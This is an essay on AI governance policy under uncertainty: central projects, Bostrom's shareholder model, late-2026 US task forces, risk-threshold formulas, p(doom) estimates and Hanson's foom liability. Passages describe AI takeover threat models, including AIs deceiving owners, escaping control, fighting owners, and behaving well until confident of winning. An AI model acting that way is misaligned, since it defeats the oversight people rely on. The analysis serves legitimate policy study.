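Supporters of central control have a good argument that AI may concentrate power even if governments don't intervene. Training the best models costs so much that few organisations can do it, and those few can run as many obedient copies as they have chips for. If progress also accelerates, a small lead can become a large one. Leaving companies alone might therefore still produce a single, unelected controller.

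Regulation does not always concentrate power. A pause applied equally to all the leading companies would let smaller ones catch up, though a pause on only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. A company is also easier to restrain than a government project, because governments can tax it, break it up or prosecute its directors. This is true only while the state is stronger than the company, so governments would have to act before a company could defeat the state.

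Supporters can also design a project with checks. Davidson and colleagues recommend enforcing rules against misuse, auditing AIs for secret loyalties and sharing the most advanced systems with several groups. A single project could do all three, for example by giving the legislature, the courts and foreign partners their own access to its AI. But they also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if the project were the only supplier. The remaining checks work only if the people running the project can't cancel them in an emergency, and a fast takeoff would give those people a strong excuse to try.

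An international agreement is also harder to verify when there are many developers. If the United States and China each had one project, inspectors would know where to go. With half a dozen companies in each country, they would have to watch them all, and one that cheated could spoil the agreement for everyone. In either case, the inspectors might not be allowed in. Even Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence secret, and a national project built to defeat a rival would have stronger reasons to keep the rival's inspectors out.

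Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising Western AI development would be good or bad overall. Hadshar and Davidson guess that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than campaign for a single project. Their view seems right on the evidence so far. A fast takeoff makes central control more attractive only to someone who trusts the controller, and nobody can test whether that trust is justified before handing over the power.

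### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has suggested a compromise between a government project and the present competition. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies continue to develop AGI, but that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Each company's home country would regulate it, and foreign shareholders would have stronger legal protection. There could be one such company or several.

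The main attraction of this model is that foreigners would lose if they sabotaged the leading project and gain if it succeeded. A government that owned part of an American company might feel less need to build a rival. The model also relies on property and company law, which people have tested for centuries, so countries could adopt it much faster than they could found a new international body. That speed would be an advantage if takeoff were close. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in 2026 was a small step toward this model.

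Owning shares doesn't guarantee control, however. In a takeoff of a few months, the host government could seize the company or ignore its foreign shareholders, and if the company had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign court could enforce their rights. This ownership model therefore depends on the law still being enforced during the takeoff. People too poor to buy shares would also get little from it.

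One critic objects that Bostrom's model would reward founders and early investors who made the world more dangerous by building AGI. The host government could recover some of the money, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the tax on incomes above a trillion dollars. It could not take nearly everything, because investors take part for the promise of a return. The model would spread the gains from AGI more widely than a race between private companies would, but it does nothing directly to align the AI or make anyone slow down.

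### What governments did in late 2026

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission was meant to use government data and supercomputers for AI in science. It left the development of the leading general models to private companies rather than bringing it into a national project.

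On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The task force coordinates policy, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. They had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. The force's charter also required it to review how companies report incidents and to recommend better responses under existing law.

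Clayton's public explanation was close to Aschenbrenner's. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks, including those from America's adversaries. That is true of some risks, such as Chinese cyberattacks, but it is true of misalignment only if the country that gets there first has used its lead to solve it.

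Two weeks later, Clayton put more emphasis on supervision. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that his task force was considering requiring companies to report incidents, after Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Clayton said that developers were responsible for what their products did, but that the government should not hold them back. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says that it will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September remained separate competitors. In December, officials met them to set dates for carrying it out, as CNA's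 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

Cooperation with China was even narrower. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad.

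Others wanted much more government control, for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that something as dangerous as AI should not belong to a few very rich men. His argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but it raises the same problem of who would control the government's AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. She was sharing an essay by Wang, who had co-written the proposal for deterrence by sabotage and was now chief AI officer at Meta, still one of the six companies in the race. Wang warned against handing society over to AI and found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are.

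## How likely must the danger be to justify extreme policy?

Someone can support an extreme policy without being certain of disaster, just as people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down. But a worldwide ban on AI or a single controller of it could lead to war or lasting tyranny, so a small chance of disaster does not automatically justify such a policy. The chance required depends on how much of the danger the policy would remove and how much harm it would do.

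### A simple threshold

Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the policy, and e the share of that risk that the policy removes. Let q be the chance that the policy itself causes a comparable catastrophe. Finally, let b be its ordinary cost, such as lost medicines and slower growth, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would destroy. Without the policy, the expected loss is p. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − e) + q + b. The policy is worth adopting if the second figure is smaller, which means that

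p > (q + b) / e

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has q = 1% and b = 0.5%. If it removes 30% of the danger, it is worth adopting when p is above 5%. If it removes only 5% of the danger, p must exceed 30%. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a ban if they disagree about how well it would work.

The value of b depends on what someone thinks a catastrophe would destroy. If they count only the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, an ordinary harm of 0.5% is as bad as 40 million deaths. If they also count all the generations that would never be born, the loss is far greater, and the same harm is a tiny fraction of it. But q does not shrink, because it is a chance of that same loss. Even with b at zero, the ban that removes 30% of the danger has a threshold of 3.3%.

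The formula compares a policy with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose a set of milder measures would remove 20% of the danger with q + b of 0.1%. Those measures are worth adopting if p is above 0.5%. The ban would remove another 10% of the danger but add 1.4 percentage points to q + b, so it is better than the milder measures only if p is above 14%.

### Splitting the risk by takeoff speed

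A single value of p hides the fact that a ban may work much better in some futures than in others. The numbers below are also invented:

| | Foom | No foom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of takeoff | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of doom if it happens | 50% | 5% | – |
| Contribution to total risk | 5 points | 4.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of that risk a ban removes | 10% | 50% | 29% |
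| Risk removed | 0.5 points | 2.25 points | 2.75 points |

Foom accounts for more than half of the danger in this example, but more than four fifths of the ban's benefit comes from scenarios without foom. If the ban's harms were equivalent to 1.5 points of risk, it would be worth adopting even for someone certain that foom was impossible, because it would remove 2.5 points. Someone who gave foom a 50% chance would put the total risk at 27.5%, nearly three times the total in this example, but the ban would remove only 3.75 points.

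This result depends on the assumption that a ban seldom stops a foom, which fits a small hidden project better than a large company's data centre. If a ban halved the risk in both cases, the total benefit would be 4.75 points, slightly more than half of it from preventing foom.

### Estimates built from stages

Many people estimate p by dividing the road to disaster into stages and multiplying the probabilities. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog did this in a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which Harms has answered at length. The blogger's figures amount to the following chances, each assuming that the earlier stages have happened:

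1. People eventually build superintelligent agents: 90%.
2. Ordinary training fails to align them: 30%.
3. Better alignment methods fail too: 30%.
4. People do not catch dangerous AIs and shut them down in time: 40%.
5. The AIs are able to defeat humanity: 80%.

Multiplying these gives about 2.6%. The blogger considers this alarmingly high, but it is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

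Harms replies that the calculation is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who reason this way often don't change their minds enough after each stage. If ordinary training had failed to align AI, for example, alignment would probably be harder than the blogger expected, and better methods would also be more likely to fail. Raising the chances of failure at stages 3 and 4 to 60% each brings the total to 7.8%. People may also overlook other routes to the same disaster. Because they tend to give each stage a middling probability, they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

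Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of the danger. Harms points out that someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. The blogger answers that each of the five figures already takes the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Harms's criticism shows that 2.6% could easily be several times too low, though it doesn't show what the right number is.

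The 2.6% estimate is also a problematic figure for judging a ban. The threshold applies to the risk without the policy, but stage 4, as Harms paraphrases it, includes the chance that governments ban dangerous AIs worldwide after a frightening incident. Without that stage, the estimate is about 6.5%. The blogger also puts the chance of other AI catastrophes, such as deliberate misuse, at about 8%, and a ban might prevent some of those. So even a self-described optimist's estimate of the relevant risk may be above the illustrative 5% threshold, though still well below the 30% one.

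### Estimates built from ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for doom to occur. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

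Barriers to AI progress, a ban, alignment and oversight could each prevent doom. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is only 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% for each unreasonably optimistic and argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone might see an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming powerful enough to cause doom. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful.

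These estimates cover the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom, so they can't be compared directly with estimates of the chance of extinction this century. A ban is one of the four possibilities. Removing it from the 50% example doubles the risk to 12.5%, which is more relevant to deciding whether to impose a ban.

Grossi (2025), one of several philosophers who have replied to Cappelen and colleagues, argues in *What are the odds?* that the four possibilities are linked. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseers are aligned. If half the promising methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, the chance that oversight fails after alignment has failed is 75% instead of 50%, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Adding a similar link between oversight and a ban raises it to 10.4%. But Cappelen and colleagues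 defined their 50% as the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so Grossi's correction applies only to people who forgot that condition when choosing their number, which would be an easy mistake.

Dung thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's method is more likely to exaggerate the risk than to understate it, because it leaves out ways to survive that nobody has thought of. For example, many superhuman AIs might all be misaligned and still prevent one another from taking over. Lists of ways to die understate the risk, because they leave out some dangers. Dung therefore proposes using survival stories to find an upper limit on the risk and disaster stories to find a lower one. In their published responses, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. But neither limit is reliable if the probabilities behind it are wrong.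 For example, an author who is too hopeful about alignment will set the upper limit too low.

Another reply, *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025), argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humans, since countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues respond that countries deter each other partly because they have comparable power, and humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence. This response is strong for a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, but weaker for AIs that humans and other AIs can still resist.

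The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares comes, according to Harms, from years of looking for solutions and finding none. It does not rest on either kind of calculation. Harms thinks most readers of their book would be wrong to finish it as pessimistic as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares's failure to find a solution is evidence that alignment is hard, but it can't show that a much larger field, with better tools and real systems to study, will fail too.

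### What experts and forecasters say

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the risk from AI, taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk below 0.01%. Yoshua Bengio puts it at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, and Yudkowsky above 95%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10–25%, and Elon Musk 10–20%, although both are building the technology. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10% in 2020.

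Surveys and forecasts give lower figures. Cappelen and colleagues compare their own estimates with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace led in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

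The next table shows what these numbers would imply for the illustrative ban, with a total cost of 1.5 points:

| Who | Estimate | Share of the risk a ban would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Impossible, as the cost exceeds the whole risk |
| Metaculus | 3% | 50% |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | 30% |
| Ord | 10% | 15% |
| Bengio | 20% | 7.5% |
| Hinton | 50% | 3% |
| Yudkowsky | above 95% | about 1.6% |

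These people were not all answering the same question, and most did not say what policies they expected governments to adopt. Still, the table shows that raising the estimated probability of doom from 3% to 10% greatly changes how effective a ban has to be, while raising it from 50% to 95% barely does. The case for a ban therefore hardly depends on Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

None of the sources is clearly the best guide. Researchers who build AI know the technology, but have no special training in predicting wars, laws or human extinction. Superforecasters have that kind of experience, but in the same tournament they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI reached that standard in 2025. Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction, since they could not receive points if it happened. A few percent is a reasonable reading of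 the surveys, but someone with good reasons for a higher estimate need not abandon it just because the median is lower.

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ almost as much. Growiec and Prettner cite 2027 from Aschenbrenner and from the *AI 2027* scenario, 2032 from Metaculus in April 2026, 2033 and 2040 from two models based on computing power, and 2047 from Grace's survey. These sources define the milestone differently. The 2047 forecast is probably out of date, because researchers answered Grace's survey before the acceleration of 2024. The dates matter because a ban has drawbacks every year it is in force. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, governments that impose a ban now must accept those drawbacks for twenty years and still keep the ban in place when it is needed.

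### Economic models of the gamble

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises one of these models, from Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In it, society can use AI to grow faster, but runs a constant risk of extinction for as long as it does so. It chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

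e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and u is how good life is at a given level of consumption. The first term is the chance of surviving for T years, and the second is how good life would then be.

In Jones's main example, AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people at first value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. It is best to stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount (logarithmic utility), society stops after 40 years, having accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefits of extra consumption fall off faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society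 stops after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

Growiec and Prettner find that the answer depends on the same assumption. They measure well-being as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive, and θ measures risk aversion. If θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

In a simplified example, a ceiling on well-being greatly reduces the risk of extinction people should accept. With θ = 2, people who consume ten times the minimum have a well-being of 0.9, and unlimited wealth could never raise it above 1. If extinction counts as zero, they should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of extinction, however large the gain in wealth. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, going from 10 to 1,000 times the minimum triples their well-being from 2.3 to 6.9,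 so they should accept a risk of up to 67% for that gain.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which they say fit most studies of how people treat risk. On that assumption, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not fall to zero. With no ceiling, the planner might take the gamble, but would still pay a lot to make it safer. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they caution that nobody knows whether people's ordinary attitude to risk is a good guide to how they should treat extinction.

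Their result is a good argument for safety research but a weaker one for a ban. The planner can decide not to build the AI without having to inspect data centres or deter other countries. In the threshold, this is a ban with e = 100% and q = 0. They also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. If people could get much of the benefit while staying in charge, the choice would be less stark.

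### Bostrom's case for going ahead

Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by considering only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

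(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that waiting is often worthwhile if safety research is making progress. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He generally favours quickly reaching the point where people could build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. So his argument counts strongly against a permanent ban, but not against a short pause that researchers use well.

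Fewer people may die during a short pause than his model implies. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are not yet old. If people always faced the same yearly risk of death, a life expectancy of 40 years would mean that 2.5% of them died each year. Starting from a 20% risk of doom, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the 2.5% death rate, but only by about 0.6 points at the 0.8% rate.

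The bigger objection is moral. Bostrom gives no weight to people who might be born later, and anyone who does would find it very hard to accept a 97% chance of extinction for any gain to the living. Even for the living, his calculation assumes that a small chance of an immensely long life makes up for a large chance of dying tomorrow. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic said the model was almost irrelevant to policy and predicted that people would use it to defend going faster. Someone replied in the paper's defence that it examines only one moral perspective, which might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he called abhorrent.

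The people who make the decision may also accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks, will choose for everyone.

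### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of past fires, but there is no record of earlier species building superintelligence. No one has a theory for calculating the risk either, as astronomers do for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether forecasters are good at predicting something that has never happened.

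Grossi reaches a similar conclusion about survival stories. Adding a fifth possibility with a 50% chance, to allow for unknown ways to survive, lowers the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If that fifth possibility were really four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.39%. Because nobody knows how many unknown possibilities there are, Grossi doubts that anyone can justify even a range for the risk.

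These are good reasons not to treat the difference between 4% and 6% as meaningful, even though it could decide whether a ban passes a 5% threshold. But a government that refuses to act until the numbers are reliable is also making a judgement, that the danger is too small to matter, and the evidence for that is no better. It can still check whether a policy would be justified at most of the probabilities that informed people find plausible. A measure with a threshold of 0.5% would be, except to people as optimistic as LeCun and the superforecasters, but a measure with a threshold of 30% would not.

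The other numbers in the formula are at least as uncertain. Dozens of people have published a value for p, but hardly anyone has published one for e or q. Grossi suggests one way a ban might increase the danger from AI itself. Funding for AI research would disappear while AI slowly kept improving itself, so the methods for controlling it would be out of date by the time it was powerful. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led governments to cut back on reactor construction and research, possibly leaving the world with older and less safe reactors. The comparison is speculative, and a ban could avoid the problem by continuing to fund safety research. But a government that imposed a ban without considering such effects would be assuming that q is zero.

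### Precaution and tiny probabilities

One response to unreliable numbers is the precautionary principle, which says that governments should avoid a course of action that has a significant chance of causing very serious harm, even if they can't calculate the chance exactly. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that if the danger builds up gradually, no single year of AI development may add enough risk to trigger the principle, although all the years together do. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development makes it harder to stop later, because people come to depend on AI, so governments should count that effect too. They also think the accumulated risk would eventually cross whatever limit the principle sets, although it might be hard to tell when.

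The principle works well when the cautious option is fairly safe. It gives little guidance about a ban backed by air strikes, because a war between nuclear powers is also a very serious harm that nobody can rule out. A government would have to compare the two dangers, so it would still need at least rough estimates of p, e and q.

Critics of precaution also worry that it could justify almost anything. If a catastrophe would destroy trillions of future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it seems to outweigh any ordinary downside. In 2007, Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary robber who has no weapon but threatens to cause immense suffering unless the victim pays. The robber can always make the threat large enough to outweigh how unlikely it is.

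But most people worried about AI are not relying on tiny probabilities. Few would call it a mugging to avoid a flight with a 5% chance of crashing. The problem arises only for people who think the probability of danger is extremely small and still want an extreme policy because the stakes are so large. The threshold formula supports them less than they might expect, because if p is one in a million, even a policy that removed all the danger would have to add less than a one in a million chance of catastrophe. Nobody could reasonably promise that a worldwide ban or a single controller of AI would stay below that limit.

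The formula does not protect against extremely expensive policies that add no catastrophic risk, because counting trillions of future lives makes any ordinary cost look negligible. A useful check is to count only the people alive today. The ban passes this check in the illustrative example with foom at 10%, because it removes 2.75 points of risk and adds the equivalent of 1.5 points, including ordinary costs equivalent to 40 million deaths. If another extreme policy passed only when its supporters counted trillions of people who might one day exist, a small error in their estimate of p could reverse the result.

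## Which policies make sense while the premises are in doubt?

Governments can act before anyone settles whether a foom is coming. They can adopt a robust policy, one that helps a lot if the danger is large and does little harm if it is small. They can prepare for stronger measures without adopting them yet. Or they can agree in advance on measures that take effect only if certain evidence appears.

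### Making developers pay for near misses

Hanson considers foom very unlikely, but he proposed a policy for it in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. For a foom to kill everyone, many things have to go wrong at once, so he expects many near misses for every such disaster. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but be unable to do much damage. If near misses cost developers a lot of money, developers will try to prevent them, and the same precautions should make the worst case less likely.

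Under his proposal, the owner of an AI that harmed someone would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum and F is a multiplier above 1, both set by law. N is the number of these eight features that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deliberately deceived people.
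- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

If M is $10 million, F is 2, and an AI does $100 million of harm with four of these features present, its owner owes $110 million × 2^4, or $1.76 billion. The owner would owe $110 million if none were present and about $28 billion if all eight were.

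M matters most when the harm is small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the economic damage from the July attack on Hugging Face as minimal. But if a court found that four of the features had contributed to the attack, OpenAI would owe at least $160 million even with H close to zero.

Under Hanson's proposal, owners would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough, and Hanson thinks it is also hard to say for foom. Anyone who might owe more than they could pay would have to buy insurance. Yudkowsky said of the proposal, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

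Nobody can sue after human extinction, but Hanson argues that the threat of lawsuits could still help prevent it, because owners would have to pay for lesser harms with the same causes. For example, if a company lets an AI send emails without supervision, the AI might defraud thousands of people. The same lack of supervision could let a more capable AI order the materials for a biological weapon. But this argument doesn't cover an AI that behaves well until it is confident of winning, because there would be no earlier harm to sue over.

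The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a related rule in 2024, under which courts would estimate the risk a developer took. Suppose that releasing an AI creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and that a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no developer could pay the $10 trillion it would owe if the disaster happened. If the same fault has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that the developer can pay for, the court would add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. On average, the developer would then pay for the whole risk. Weil's rule targets the danger more directly, but it requires courts to estimate tiny probabilities on which experts differ by a factor of 100 or more. Courts would find it easier to count Hanson's features, although lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI's values had "changed greatly".

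Hanson's formula may cost more than he intended if foom turns out to be impossible. Many AI products now act as agents and do a wide range of tasks, so those two features would contribute to many ordinary accidents. With M at $10 million and F at 2, an agent that wrongly deleted $1,000 worth of files could cost its owner $40 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by making M much smaller or by not counting those two features, but then developers would pay less for near misses that did little damage.

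Liability also deters only people who have something to lose. Byrnes's small group could not pay billions of dollars, and might not know that it needed insurance. If insurers refused to cover anyone, the rule would amount to a ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei's view that liability should remain but can't ensure safety on its own. Amodei also wants companies to pay only when they have failed to take reasonable care, which is a weaker standard than Hanson proposes.

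### Preparing without deciding

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed a strategy it calls "radical optionality", which Winter and Bullock (2026) describe in *Radical Optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock think that within ten years AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules it will need. They also think governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the institutions to do so will take years.

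The strategy is radical because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend. They think governments should accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure that has a 95% chance of being wasted. They worry mainly about rules that slow innovation or lock in a mistake. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law about home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

Most of Winter and Bullock's recommendations are about information. They want companies to report sensitive test results and security measures to the government in confidence, and to publish the less sensitive information. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their account, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock also want auditors to check whether companies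 follow their own safety policies, and a federal law to protect employees who report serious dangers. California already gives such reports special protection, but only for employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks.

They also want agencies to be able to update the rules quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1. An agency could have revised the bill's cost criterion much faster than the legislature could have passed another law.

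Someone who expects foom will object that postponing strict rules relies on governments noticing the danger in time. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might not be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious risks were already appearing. Even a well-informed agency could act too late if it had to ask Congress for new powers during a three-month takeoff. Preparing for a fast takeoff therefore has to include giving officials the legal power to stop a dangerous project, with limits on when they can use it.

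Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier AI, but governments could apply the same approach to a worldwide halt by developing ways to verify one before deciding whether they wanted it. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

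Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if someone used ten chips out of a million, the same check would have only a 0.3% chance of finding any. So random checks could work well against a large company but would be almost useless against a very small project.

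Preparation can be worthwhile even for people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that evidence justifying a halt will appear, and that the danger in that case is 50%. Suppose also that an improvised halt would remove a tenth of the danger and a prepared one four tenths. Preparation then lowers the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the chance of such evidence is only 1%, preparation still lowers the risk by 0.15 points, which is equivalent to saving 12 million of the people now alive. Preparation could also do harm by making a mistaken halt easier to impose, but governments could stop preparing at any time without having closed any data centres.

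### Making society harder to damage

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate existential risk reliably. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. To deal with the uncertainty, they recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. Governments would protect whistleblowers, fund research on risks, help defenders use AI and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because a failure at one of them could do enormous damage.

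Winter and Bullock support several of the same measures for a different reason. They want governments to be ready to intervene in AI development, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor hope to make drastic intervention unnecessary.

Computer security shows the promise and the difficulty of resilience. Winter and Bullock mention that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If defenders have such a model first, they can fix many flaws before criminals find them. But there may be a lot to fix, as Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

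The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's approach fails if self-improvement takes off. Suppose, for example, that most organisations take six months to install a new defence. In that time, AI's ability to attack would grow to about 1.4 times its original level if it doubled every year, but to 64 times if it doubled every month. Better AI might also speed up the defenders, but hospitals and power companies would still need time to test changes before relying on them.

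Resilience is still useful if a fast takeoff is possible, because it also helps against hackers, engineered diseases and slower accidents. It could delay a superintelligence that had to gain control of computers or factories. But relying on resilience alone would be a mistake, because the argument for doing so assumes that premise 2 is false.

### Promises that depend on evidence

Developers and governments can also agree in advance on what they will do if a particular danger appears. Such an agreement would require little of them unless the danger appeared, and it could reserve a pause in development for when it would be most useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current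 models can act as agents and sometimes deceive people.

His own company has shown one weakness of such promises. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had a good reason, because if one developer paused, a less careful one could take the lead. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when competitors are most likely to neglect safety.

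In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of AI research, Amodei argued for slowing down in a coordinated way. His essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and he uses the phrase for developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
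2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

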